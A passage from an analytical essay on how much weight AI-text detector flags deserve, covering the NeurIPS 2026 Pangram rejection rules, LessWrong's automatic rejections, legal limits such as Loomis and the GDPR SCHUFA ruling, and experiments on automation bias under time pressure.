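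The cap also doesn't affect what a teacher does with a flag. With a 1% false-positive rate and an 80% detection rate, a flag is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 80. But in the example above, a teacher who treats a flag as proof would still be wrong about more than a third of the students she accuses, and she wouldn't be breaking any rule.

### Different consequences for different evidence

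An institution can keep its harshest response for the strongest evidence and ask questions when the evidence is weaker. NeurIPS tried this in 2026 in its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view instead of reporting experiments. The track required authors to write their papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing or similarly minor changes. The chairs thought that machine-written argument is often slick but departs from what its authors meant, so reviewers have to do the checking that the authors skipped.

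NeurIPS (2026) explains how the chairs enforced the rule with Pangram. The detector divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words, flags each window whose probability of containing AI text exceeds 0.75, and reports the share of windows flagged. It flagged every window in 28% of the submissions. The chairs found this surprisingly high, so they tested Pangram on a control group of 159 papers from the 2022 meeting of FAccT, a conference on the social effects of computing, all from before ChatGPT. It flagged fewer than half of the windows in each of these papers.

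The chairs then worried that one machine-written sentence might make Pangram flag a whole window. They tried smaller windows on ten position papers that ChatGPT had written for the test. The average share flagged fell from 100% to 91% with windows of about 100 words, and to 62% with windows of about 50. At a cutoff of 90%, Pangram caught all ten papers with the default windows, seven with the 100-word windows and none with the 50-word ones. The chairs settled on 100 words. This reduced the share of real submissions scoring 90% or more from 42.7% to 12.7%, so window size mattered more to most authors than any cutoff the chairs were likely to choose.

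deBoer has shown how sensitive Pangram can be to the size of the excerpt. After it labelled a passage of his as entirely AI, he cut the passage into smaller pieces and it labelled those human. He also reports that machine text embedded in human text could come out as 100% human, and human text embedded in machine text as 100% AI. His trials were informal, but they are a good reason not to assume that a result obtained with one window size holds for another.

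The chairs' final rule had four parts.

| Share of windows flagged | Further evidence required | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | none | rejected without appeal | 77 |
| 80% or more | an author has several solo papers, at least one of them scoring this high, or has had another paper rejected without review | rejected without appeal | 79 |
| 50% or more | the authors declared no AI use, or made no declaration | rejected without appeal | 22 |
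| 80% to 90% | none | rejected unless the authors prove that they complied | 123 |

A total of 178 papers (18.4% of the submissions) were rejected immediately, and another 12.7% had to be defended. The first row contains fewer papers than it should, since 12.7% of the submissions, or about 123, scored 90% or more. The chairs presumably counted the other 46 in the next two rows. If so, further evidence led to the final rejection of about 55 papers whose scores alone would not have been enough.

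This is close to adding up weights, because a lower score is enough when other evidence points the same way. Whether it works depends on how strong each additional piece of evidence is, which the chairs do not estimate. Several solo papers from one author in one season are plausible evidence of machine writing, because few people can write that much alone, and this evidence doesn't depend on Pangram. Another rejected paper is much weaker evidence if Pangram was also the reason for that rejection, since one quirk of style could explain both results.

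An author who wrote every word herself would declare that she used no AI, but so might one who is lying. Her declaration rules out one innocent explanation for a high score, that she had a chatbot fix her grammar, as the policy allowed, and the detector gave those edits too much weight. It doesn't make a false alarm on purely human prose any less likely. An author who made no declaration may only have overlooked the question.

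### How well the tests support the rejections

The control group of 159 papers had no false flags, which supports a false-positive rate of at most about 2%. But the chairs ran that test with the default windows and used 100-word windows for the rejections. The control papers were also written without access to chatbots, whereas some innocent authors in 2026 used one for permitted copy-editing.

The chairs ran a different test for those authors. They took a random passage of about 100 words from each of ten FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, revise it in various ways. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden kinds of use but none of the passages with permitted edits. It also never flagged a passage in which the model had written the last 20% or less. However, zero flags in ten cases is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 26%, and testing several kinds of edit on the same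 ten passages adds little information.

The difference between a false-positive rate of 2% and one of 26% is large enough to change the decision. Suppose 30% of the papers broke the rule, and a cutoff of 90% catches 70% of those, as it caught seven of the ten ChatGPT papers. The chance that a paper above the cutoff broke the rule is then 94% if the false-positive rate is 2%, and 54% if it is 26%.

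The true rate is probably much closer to 2%. A paper reached the top category only if Pangram flagged nine tenths of its windows. If errors in different windows were independent, an honest author's paper would almost never reach that threshold. The errors are correlated, because one person usually edits the whole paper with the same tool, but the threshold still gives some protection. Saha and colleagues' test of polished peer reviews also supports the lower figure, since Pangram labelled 3.1% of them "AI", although reviews are much shorter than papers. The chairs could have settled this fairly cheaply by having a model copy-edit all 159 FAccT papers in full and then running Pangram on them with 100-word windows.

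### Who has to prove what

The 123 authors who could appeal had until 15 June 2026 to send a version history of their paper. They had to identify a version from before they used AI, one from just after the AI's most substantial edits, and the final one. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that humans had checked the result. The chairs say they may consider well-argued equivalents. An author who wrote without AI, in a program that keeps no history, would need such an equivalent because she has no "before" and "after" versions to compare. If she can't find one, the flag alone has decided her case, even though her score was in the range the chairs call strong but not decisive.

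NeurIPS defends putting the burden on authors. People who use AI extensively but responsibly are often indistinguishable from people who don't check what it writes, and the chairs think it would be wrong to make the research community do the work of telling them apart. They expect authors to keep the necessary records by default in future. The argument is reasonable, but it would be stronger if authors had known before they started writing which records they would need.

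The chairs published their account before the deadline, so it doesn't include the results of the appeals. Those results will also be hard to interpret, because an author who fails to produce a history may have cheated or may have kept no drafts. Letting authors appeal a random sample of the 178 outright rejections would have been more informative, because the chairs could then have estimated how often their strictest rule was wrong.

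### A strong flag can be weak evidence

Even if Pangram never misidentified who wrote the words, its flag might not be strong evidence of what a conference cares about. Jessica Hullman's *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* shows this with a small model. She assumes that reviewers mainly want to screen out authors who let AI do their thinking, and divides authors into three types. Type A authors have their own ideas and do much of the writing. Type B authors leave much of the thinking and writing to AI. Type C authors have their own ideas but get AI to write them up.

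She supposes that 40% of authors are A, 40% are B and 20% are C. The detector flags nearly all the papers by B and C, and about one in 10,000 by A. Hardly any flagged papers come from A, so the chance that a flagged paper comes from B is

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 2/3

If rejecting an acceptable paper is twice as bad as accepting an unacceptable one, the threshold for rejection is also two thirds, so a flagged paper is exactly at the threshold. Raising the share of C to 25% at the expense of A lowers the chance that a flagged paper is unacceptable to 62%, and the flag alone no longer justifies rejection. The flag alone is also not enough if wrongful rejections are three times as bad.

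By her figures, the detector flags practically every paper by B. It also flags a third of the acceptable papers, those by A and C, because C wrote a third of them. As evidence that a paper is unacceptable, the detector's flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3, almost the same as a flag from OpenAI's 2023 classifier. As evidence that a machine wrote the text, the detector's flag has a ratio of about 10,000. A better detector would not raise the first ratio, because the false flags fall on C's papers, not A's. According to The Week's *Pangram*, the company claims only one error in 24,000 cases, but putting that rate into the model leaves the ratio at 3.

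A pass is far more informative in this model. If the detector catches 97% of B's papers, the ratio for a pass is about 0.04, which would lower a 40% suspicion to 3%. A conference that cared only about careless authors could use the detector to clear papers quickly, but would still have to read the flagged ones. This works only if few people let AI do the thinking and then write the text themselves or disguise the AI's text. Hullman leaves out this type of author because she considers it much less likely.

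She says her shares are guesses. The position paper track had explicitly banned C's way of working, so a C paper is a violation and the much higher ratio applies. The chairs answer the deeper objection by saying that a reader can't tell B from C. Her model supports them, because the flag doesn't indicate which of the two wrote a paper. It also shows how much the outcome depends on whether the ban on C is justified, which a detector can't determine.

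The threshold for acting on a signal also depends on how severe the response is. One reader of her post suggests privately returning a flagged paper and asking the author to rewrite it. If returning an honest author's paper does half as much harm as letting a bad paper through, the threshold falls to one third, and a two-thirds chance that the paper is bad is more than enough to return it. Another reader objects that these harms vary from paper to paper, so no single threshold is right for all of them.

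Hullman also worries that the rule will teach authors to put effort into avoiding the features that detectors pick up, which has nothing to do with thinking more carefully. Some writers already do this. Alex Kirshner wrote in Slate, as quoted in The Week, that he runs his work through Pangram before publication and has rewritten his own sentences so that they pass. False-positive rates don't measure this burden on honest writers. Hullman still thinks that, at present, the flood of questionable papers harms science more than discouraging people from writing with AI does.

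### Automatic rejection

Some institutions act on the score without anyone reading the text. LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, lets members publish text that a language model wrote or substantially edited, but only inside a block labelled with the model's name. The site automatically rejects any post that scores above a cutoff on its detection system. This rule already applied to new members, and in March 2026 the site extended it to established members and announced that it would also lower the cutoff. It did not publish the cutoff or an error rate.

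The moderators adopted the policy because readers treat a post as its author's testimony. If someone asks the author why she is so confident of a claim, she should not have to reply that a model wrote the sentence and she doesn't really believe it. They automated the decision partly because, by their own account, they had enforced the old policy fairly consistently on new members but very inconsistently on established ones.

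Nobody has read the post before the site rejects it, so the prior is the base rate. If 5% of posts break the rule, the prior odds are 1 to 19. If a wrongful rejection is nine times as bad as a miss, the odds that a post breaks the rule must exceed 9 to 1 to justify rejecting it, so the score's likelihood ratio must be above 171. A detector with a ratio of 1,000 could justify automatic rejection down to a base rate of about 0.9%.

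This makes a single cutoff for new and established members questionable. Suppose half of new members' posts break the rule but only 2% of established members' posts do, and a score above the cutoff is 100 times as likely for a post that breaks the rule as for one that doesn't. A rejection would be right 99% of the time for new members and 67% of the time for established ones. The moderators, who say that members too often misjudge how much of their text comes from a model, would probably reply that established members do this too and that treating everyone alike is valuable in itself. Both points are fair, but the first is about how often established members break the rule, which the moderators could check by reading a sample of rejected posts.

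The rule is easier to defend because a mistake does relatively little harm. A wrongly rejected author loses one post on one website, can contact the moderators, and isn't publicly accused. One moderator offered to check heavily edited posts before publication and to let authors skip the labelled blocks if they stood behind the text.

Automatic enforcement can also change what the rule is. The written policy counts text that a model substantially revised as the model's output, and a footnote leaves the moderators to judge what is substantial, without giving a criterion. Neel Nanda, an AI researcher, asked about four of his popular posts. He had dictated a draft of each, had a model turn it into prose, and edited the result, so the policy, taken literally, seemed to him to cover them. The moderators told him the posts were fine, partly because he had started from dictation and partly because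 the detector gave all four a score of 0.0. Members who hear this can reasonably conclude that the score is what counts.

### Bans on relying on the score alone

Many organisations forbid decisions based on an AI detector alone. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, takes this position even on the best detectors. The Guild tested five detectors on ten of its own articles from 2020 to 2022. Pangram rated all ten as 0% AI, while Sidekicker rated every one as at least 71% AI. The Guild wants publishers to disclose their methods and give authors a chance to defend themselves.

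A ban on acting on a flag alone requires a second reason but does not limit how much weight the flag gets once there is one. The fiction reviewer can comply by noting that a flagged story also struck her as oddly smooth. Those two reasons overlap, and together they make machine writing only 27% likely, so rejecting the story would follow the rule but probably be a mistake. The ban can also be too strict. With a base rate of 5%, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 makes machine writing 98% likely, but she would still have to wait for another reason, however weak.

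Even so, requiring a second reason that doesn't depend on the detector has some merit. It can catch mistakes that a measured ratio doesn't cover, such as pasting in the wrong file or meeting an author unlike anyone in the test. It also gives the author something she can answer, such as a question about where an odd quotation came from. She can't rebut a number, and Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, has described his detector as essentially a black box that can't explain in detail why it flags a text.

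Courts have gone further and restricted decisive reliance as well as sole reliance. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a sentencing judge had mentioned Eric Loomis's high-risk score from COMPAS, the program that predicts reoffending. Loomis objected that he couldn't examine how the program worked because its maker treated this as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A score also can't be the "determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Judges must name other factors that independently support the sentence, and the report containing the score must carry written warnings, including that the score is based on data about groups.

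Taken literally, a ban on determinative use leaves a score with no use at all, because a score that changes the outcome breaks the rule and one that doesn't has no effect. The Loomis court upheld the sentence partly because the judge said he had used the score to corroborate his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. If that is true, the score made no difference. But a judge who has already seen the score can't easily know what he would have done without it, so he could have been wrong, in which case the rule failed to catch a score that changed the sentence.

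A more workable version would set a minimum for the other evidence. Suppose the magazine requires a 90% probability before it rejects a story. It could also require the reviewer to have reached 76%, the bottom of the decisive range at that threshold, before she saw the flag. Then even a reviewer who regarded the flag as proof could reject only the stories that a careful reviewer could, provided she recorded her estimate first. This limits the flag's weight without relying on her arithmetic. A rule that the flag is "not determinative", with no number attached, leaves each judge to decide how much other evidence is enough.

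European law comes closer to basing its limits on the weight people actually give a score. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A woman in Germany was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the agency could say it decided nothing and the bank could not explain how the score was produced.

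Under this test, whether the law applies depends on how closely the outcome follows the score, even if a person signs off at the end. The Court did not set a threshold, and the quality of the score is not part of the test. A bank that nearly always follows an excellent score is covered, while one that follows a worthless score half of the time may not be. Article 22 still allows heavy reliance on a score when the automated decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. For contracts and consent, the required safeguards include the right to contest the decision and to have a person review it.

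Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. High-risk uses include credit scoring and detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests. A detector for homework may fall outside that wording, and one at a fiction magazine almost certainly does. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and test monitoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

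Article 14 requires that people be able to disregard an output, but it doesn't say when they should or how much weight to give it. Its most concrete requirement covers systems that identify people remotely, for example by face. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it, although the law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement as disproportionate. If each of the two catches half of the false matches and they err independently, a quarter get through. If both start from the computer's suggestion and are misled by the same resemblance, the second check could add almost nothing, and close to half would get through.

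## How people weigh rough signals, and what time pressure changes

A reviewer who has never calculated a likelihood ratio still gives a flag some weight, and researchers can infer that weight from her decisions. In some experiments people give such signals too much weight, and in others too little. The difference seems to depend on how strong the signal is and whether people have an opinion of their own. People in a hurry often follow a computer's advice more, which helps if the advice is much better than their own judgment and can do harm if it isn't.

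### Guessing how strong a signal is

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people a card game with no time pressure. A computer picked one of two decks at random, drew a card and showed its suit. One deck had more diamonds, and the other had more spades by the same proportion. The players then stated the probability that the card came from each deck, and accurate answers improved their chance of a bonus. If diamonds make up 60% of one deck and 40% of the other, a diamond has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the right answer for the first deck is 60%. The players knew the exact card counts, but the decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, so the counts were hard to turn into percentages.

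Almost everyone moved in the right direction, but they moved too far after weak evidence and not far enough after strong evidence. On the logarithmic scale, they treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two thirds as strong. They switched from overreacting to underreacting where the right answer was about 64%, a likelihood ratio of 1.8. In a follow-up with another 500 people and several different priors, the switch came at 68%, a ratio of 2.1.

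The economists' explanation is that people can easily tell which way a piece of evidence points, but have only a rough idea of how strong it is. Because they know their estimate is rough, they shade it towards the strength that evidence usually has. This makes weak evidence seem stronger and strong evidence seem weaker. One version of the model gives a simple formula, in which each weight is the natural logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

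perceived weight = *k* × (true weight)^β

If *k* and β (beta) were both 1, people would weigh every signal correctly. If β were 0, they would give every signal the same weight. The card players' answers fit a *k* of 0.88 and a β of 0.76, which produces these estimates:

| Right answer | True likelihood ratio | Ratio people act on | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1.08 | 1.14 | 53% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.6 | 61% |
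| 74% | 2.8 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.0 | 83% |
| 95% | 19 | 7.4 | 88% |

Overweighting weak evidence does little harm in a single decision, because it moves the estimate only from 52% to 53%. It could do more harm if someone overweighted each of ten such signals. But the players also reacted less to several cards than to one card of the same combined strength, which would offset part of the error.

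Psychologists had mostly concluded that people react too little to evidence. Augenblick and colleagues point out that the experiments behind this conclusion hardly ever used weak evidence. In the 21 papers covered by a 2019 survey, no single card or ball used as evidence pointed to the right answer less than 60% of the time. Griffin and Tversky showed in 1992 that people respond too little to differences in how well a signal discriminates and in the size of the sample behind it. A reviewer might therefore trust an error rate measured on 20 stories almost as much as one measured on 2,000.

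The pattern also appears when people have no numbers. The researchers asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning, then told them whether the next shot had gone in and asked again. The fans overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, which are weak evidence of who will win, and underreacted to baskets in the fourth quarter, which are much stronger evidence. Prices in betting markets, covering about 260,000 sporting events, and in options on the American stock market also moved too much while the outcome was far off and the news was weak. This overreaction disappeared as the outcome approached.

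OpenAI's old detector is close to the point where people switch between giving a signal too much weight and giving it too little. Its flag and its pass differ in strength, as cards do in the version of the game where the two decks do not mirror each other. People were even less sensitive to strength in that version. Its curve, with a *k* of 0.84 and a β of 0.56, predicts that the reviewer would treat the flag's ratio of 2.9 as 2.4, and the pass's 0.81 as 0.71. Starting from an even chance, she would answer 70% after a flag instead of 74%, and 41% after a pass instead of 45%. Someone who knew the detector's error rates would therefore weigh its flag roughly correctly.

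In practice the reviewer may see only a red label. If the model is right, she will give it about as much weight as she thinks such labels usually deserve. She would give too much weight to a flag from a poor detector and too little to one from an excellent detector, because she can't tell them apart. The model assumes that she notices the signal, knows which way it points and realises that her estimate of its strength is rough. A reviewer who takes "98% AI" literally doesn't realise that her estimate is rough, and could overrate the flag by much more than the card players did.

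### When people have their own opinion

The card players had no opinion about the deck before they saw the card, but a reviewer who has read a story usually has an opinion of it. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, reanalysed an earlier experiment that measured how people combine their own opinion with a signal. In each of 480 groups, eleven people judged in turn whether a news story was real or fake. Each person recorded a first impression, saw the earlier participants' answers and then gave a final answer. A third of the groups had no AI. Another third saw an AI's verdict before the first impression, and the rest saw it after it.

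The AI was right about 75% of the stories. In a pilot study, people's own impressions were right 51.5% of the time. If the AI was equally accurate on real and fake stories, its verdict had a likelihood ratio of 3, almost the same as the reviewer's flag. A person's impression had a ratio of about 1.06. On the logarithmic scale, the AI's verdict should therefore have counted about 18 times as much as an impression. When the verdict appeared after the first impression, people gave it about half as much weight as the impression (0.49, with a 95% interval of 0.33 to 0.67).

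This doesn't prove that they gave the AI less than its measured weight. The analysis can estimate only the ratio between the two weights, so someone who weighed the AI correctly but greatly overrated her own impression would produce the same result. The fiction reviewer could likewise give the flag exactly its 4.6 decibans and still overrule it every time, because she trusts her own ability to recognize machine prose far more than she should.

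People also differ widely around the average. Lu and colleagues found that a majority gave the AI less weight than their own impression, while a minority gave it more. Unless they have other evidence, people in the minority will side with the AI whenever it disagrees with their impression. A small increase in the weight someone gives the signal can therefore make it determine their decision rather than just influence it.

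In their mathematical model, the effect is large when people can see one another's answers. Suppose each person's own impression is right 70% of the time. If everyone gives the AI slightly less weight than their own impression, the group settles on the right answer in 89% of the cases where the AI is right and 62% of those where it is wrong. If everyone gives it slightly more weight, they all copy the AI, starting with the first person, and the group is right in all of the cases where the AI is right and none of those where it is wrong. Ten reviewers who copied a detector in this way would provide no more evidence than the detector alone.

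Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for a different comparison, in which people discount advice from an algorithm more than advice from other people, particularly after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. The opposite is algorithm appreciation. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, mainly found appreciation in three experiments with about 1,500 participants in total. Participants estimated how many people were in a photograph, saw a suggested number and could then revise their estimate. The researchers attributed the suggestion either to an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or to the average guess of 5,000 people.

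In the first experiment, people who thought the suggestion came from an algorithm moved further towards it than people who thought it came from a crowd. The difference in the share of the distance they moved was about 11 percentage points on easy photographs, and another 3.6 points on hard ones. In the third experiment, some suggestions were twice the true number. People gave these less weight whatever the source, but the drop was larger for the algorithm, at more than 14 points compared with 11 for the crowd. The same people could therefore prefer algorithms in general and still discount their bad advice more heavily.

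Neither aversion nor appreciation shows whether people give an algorithm the right weight, because both describe how people treat it relative to another adviser. In the first two experiments, the suggestion was always the true number, so anyone who moved only part of the way toward it was less accurate than if they had adopted it, whichever adviser they preferred.

Some of the disagreement between these studies probably comes from whether people had evidence of their own. The card players could give all their attention to one signal, while the news readers had already committed to an opinion and were reluctant to abandon it. Timing also mattered, since an AI verdict counted as much as about 6.1 answers from earlier participants when shown before the first impression, and about 3.5 when shown after it. The effect of difficulty is less clear. Bogert and colleagues found that people leaned on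 algorithms more when the task was hard, but they cite earlier experiments in which difficulty made no difference or had the opposite effect. The card players also had the information to calculate the right weight, while people in the other two experiments had to judge the adviser's quality themselves. Of these conditions, the experiments described here isolated only the order in which people saw the advice and the difficulty of the photographs, changing each while keeping the signal's strength the same.

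### When an aid makes people less accurate

Sometimes people do better without the signal. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. An automated aid was right for 85% of the images. The novices were right 88.3% of the time without the aid and 86.3% with it.

In each set of 60 images, half of which contained a weapon, the aid raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon. An alarm therefore had a likelihood ratio of 3.6, not much more than the reviewer's flag. When the aid reported no weapon, the ratio was about 0.05, which is much stronger evidence. The aid made the novices more willing to report a weapon but no better at telling bags with weapons from harmless ones. Their accuracy fell by about four percentage points on harmless bags and hardly changed on bags with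 weapons. If they had weighted each result by its likelihood ratio, the aid could not have made them less accurate on average.

An aid that is much more accurate than its users helps them, though usually by less than it could. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. After each answer, participants saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system and could change their answer. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time. The system raised their accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have reached 92.3% by copying it every time. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* reports that people who search baggage with an aid also fall short of the statistical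 ideal.

You therefore can't tell from an aid's accuracy alone whether it will do more good than harm. The 85% accurate aid made people worse because they were already right 88% of the time, but an equally accurate aid might well have helped the face matchers, who were right only 65% of the time without one. A magazine that wants to know whether a detector helps its reviewers needs to measure how well they do without it.

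### What happens when people have less time

*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarizes experiments by Rice and Keller (2009) in which time pressure seemed to improve people's performance with a highly reliable aid. With enough time, people tended to ignore the aid and did worse than it would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed it more and matched or exceeded its performance.

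Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, did not find this benefit in two luggage-screening experiments. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image, and worked alone, with a highly reliable aid or with a poor one. When the advice came before the inspection, people did worse with less time, whether or not they had an aid. When it came afterwards, only those without an aid did worse with less time. Hurrying did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

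In the face-matching experiment, each pair of photographs disappeared after 2, 5 or 10 seconds. People changed their answers in 17.7% of cases when they had seen the faces for 2 seconds and in 14.8% when they had seen them for 10. Hua and colleagues suggest this happened because first answers were worse after a brief look, so they disagreed with the system more often. The final answers were almost as accurate after 2 seconds (77.6%) as after 10 (79.8%).

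The extra switching was an improvement, because people had started out giving the system less weight than its measured accuracy justified. The system's verdicts were right 92.3% of the time, a likelihood ratio of about 12. Even when people said they were "definitely" sure of their first answer, they were right only 74% of the time, a ratio of 2.8. If the system's errors were independent of theirs, they should have accepted every one of its verdicts.

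The experiment gives weaker evidence about how hurried people handle the system's mistakes, because the system made only two in each time condition. After people saw these wrong verdicts, their accuracy on those pairs fell by 44% with 2 seconds, 45% with 5 seconds and 31% with 10 seconds, relative to their first answers. The difference between the time conditions was not statistically significant. The time limit also applied only to looking at the faces. Participants could think about the system's verdict for as long as they liked, but couldn't look at the photographs again.

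#### A clearer rise in bad advice followed

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying written rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between working with and without an on-screen timer. When they saw the AI's advice first, they matched its inferior or wrong recommendations 51% of the time without a timer and 56% with one, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had worked with a timer kept hurrying after it was removed, which made the two conditions harder to compare.

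The second experiment avoided this problem by assigning each of 316 people to work either with timers or without them for the whole session. The scores in the table give half a point for an inferior medicine.

| Help from the AI | Score without timers | Score with timers | Bad advice matched without timers | Bad advice matched with timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | – | – |
| Before the person's own answer | 77% | 74% | 41% | 59% |
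| After the person's own answer | 79% | 76% | 36% | 44% |

The rise from 41% to 59% is the clearest evidence in these studies that hurrying can make people follow bad advice. But Swaroop and colleagues counted every answer that matched a bad recommendation, including answers people would have chosen anyway. Such answers may account for some of the increase, because people without any AI did much worse under time pressure.

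The timers also made good advice more valuable. Seeing the AI's recommendation first was associated with a score 11 points higher without timers and 23 points higher with them. People who saw advice answered in 41 seconds on average instead of 76, and lost only three points of accuracy. But they accepted many more of the AI's mistakes, which the average score barely reflected.

As in the news experiment, people differed from one another. Those who followed bad advice more often in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half too. The researchers could not reliably use personality questionnaires to predict who these people would be.

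#### How often experts went wrong, and by how much

Most of these participants were members of the public. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) instead recruited 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff for *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. Participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, while shown an AI's estimate. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. One type of DNA test requires at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%.

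The experts switched to an AI verdict that contradicted their earlier one in only 67 of 560 cases. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38. The study counts those 38 cases, about 7% of the total, as automation bias. Of these, 19 happened with the countdown and 19 without it, so there is no sign that time pressure made this error more frequent. The 7% is a share of all cases, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the risk must have been higher when the AI was wrong and the expert had been right.

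When the AI did mislead them, the experts missed the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But this compares only 19 estimates with 19 others, and both sets varied widely. If the estimates are treated as independent, the difference of 8.4 points has a standard error of about 6, so it could easily be due to chance. Across all images, the average error with the AI's help was 12.2 points with the countdown and 11.7 without.

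On a scale of how closely the experts followed the AI overall, where 0 means keeping the first estimate and 1 means adopting the AI's, the average rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under the countdown, a statistically significant change. However, the scale counts any change from the first estimate, even one away from the AI's. Rosbach and colleagues took the two estimates weeks apart, and the ten-second limit probably made people's estimates less steady. Some of the increase may therefore reflect inconsistency rather than greater reliance on the AI.

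Hurrying can even make people follow advice less. Swaroop and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Cao and colleagues in which people answered before they saw the AI's recommendation. Shortening the time for the first answer did not consistently increase their reliance on the AI, and shortening the time to reconsider afterwards usually reduced it. Perhaps hurried people tend to keep whatever answer they already have, which would be the AI's if its advice came first and their own if they had to answer before seeing it. In that case, a hurried fiction reviewer would be more likely to accept the detector's label if it is already on the screen when she opens a story.

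### Why a hurried person might let the flag decide

One possible explanation is that hurried people stop at the first useful clue. In one such shortcut, which psychologists call take-the-best, a person considers the clues in order of how reliable she thinks they are and decides on the first that favours one answer over the other. If she puts the detector first, she decides by its flag and never weighs the story itself. She may do this even if she doesn't think the flag is especially strong, as long as she thinks it is the best clue available.

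Another possibility is anchoring, in which someone starts from the AI's answer and gradually adjusts it as she thinks about the case. With less time, she stops adjusting sooner. Swaroop and colleagues favour this explanation and cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues, in which extra time reduced the influence of an AI's recommendation. Under both explanations, a flag should have more influence if it appears first, as the AI's advice did in the alien and news experiments. Later evidence should still have some effect under anchoring, but none under take-the-best once the flag has decided the case. None of these experiments tested which explanation is right by introducing new evidence after the advice.

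The 2021 luggage experiment gives more direct evidence that people check less. Participants saw each bag for a fifth of a second, then uncovered it piece by piece with a small movable window, which let the researchers measure how much of the image each person searched. On bags without a weapon, people stopped searching earlier when they had an aid, and also when they had 5 seconds instead of 10. Someone who searches less has less evidence to set against the aid's verdict, so the verdict can determine her answer in more cases even if she gives it the same weight.

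But Rieger and colleagues did not find that time pressure made people depend more on the aid. Time pressure and the aid each shortened the search, but their combined effect was not significantly larger than the sum of their separate effects. Time pressure mainly made people miss more weapons. They may have missed some because they ran out of time, since the experiment counted no answer as "no weapon". The researchers also note that their aid was less accurate than the participants, who had little reason to depend on it. In a medical search task that Hua and colleagues cite, people with a highly reliable aid did search X-rays less when under greater time pressure.

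A third explanation is that hurried people are more often unsure, and unsure people follow the computer. The face-matching results clearly show the second part.

| Confidence in first answer | Switched to the system's answer when it was right | Switched when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Guess" | 30% | 33% |
| "Probably" | 16% | 15% |
| "Definitely" | 7% | 7% |

The percentages include people who already agreed with the system and so had no reason to switch. When the system was right and people disagreed with it, roughly 70% of those who were guessing changed their answer, compared with just over a quarter of those who felt certain. At each level of confidence, people were about as likely to switch to a wrong verdict as to a right one. They seem to have decided whether to follow the system based on how unsure they were, and to have had little idea when it was mistaken.

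This strategy was reasonable in that experiment because half of the pairs showed the same person, so someone who had no idea after two seconds was right to assume an even chance. A reviewer who has only skimmed a story may feel just as undecided, even though the base rate is only 5%. If she mistakes that feeling for an even chance, she will estimate 74% after a flag instead of 13%, even if she uses the right likelihood ratio.

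She would have weighed the flag correctly but started from the wrong prior, so an editor who knew the base rate and saw only her conclusion would think she had multiplied the odds by 55. Teaching her the detector's error rates would not fix her mistake, because she already gives the flag the weight they support.

None of these experiments tests whether hurried people mistake cases they haven't read for evenly balanced ones, so that explanation is an inference. In the face-matching task and the 2021 luggage task, half of the cases had the property that people were looking for, so treating uncertainty as an even chance didn't lead to errors. Augenblick and colleagues varied the prior in their follow-up card game, and people gave it about 94% to 98% of the weight it deserved. But those players could see the prior in the number of decks on the screen, and nobody was hurrying them. A direct test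 would be to give people a few seconds with each case from a set where the property is rare, and ask for their estimate just before the flag appears. If they answered close to 50%, they would have made the mistake before seeing the flag.

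## What happened when busy staff were given flags
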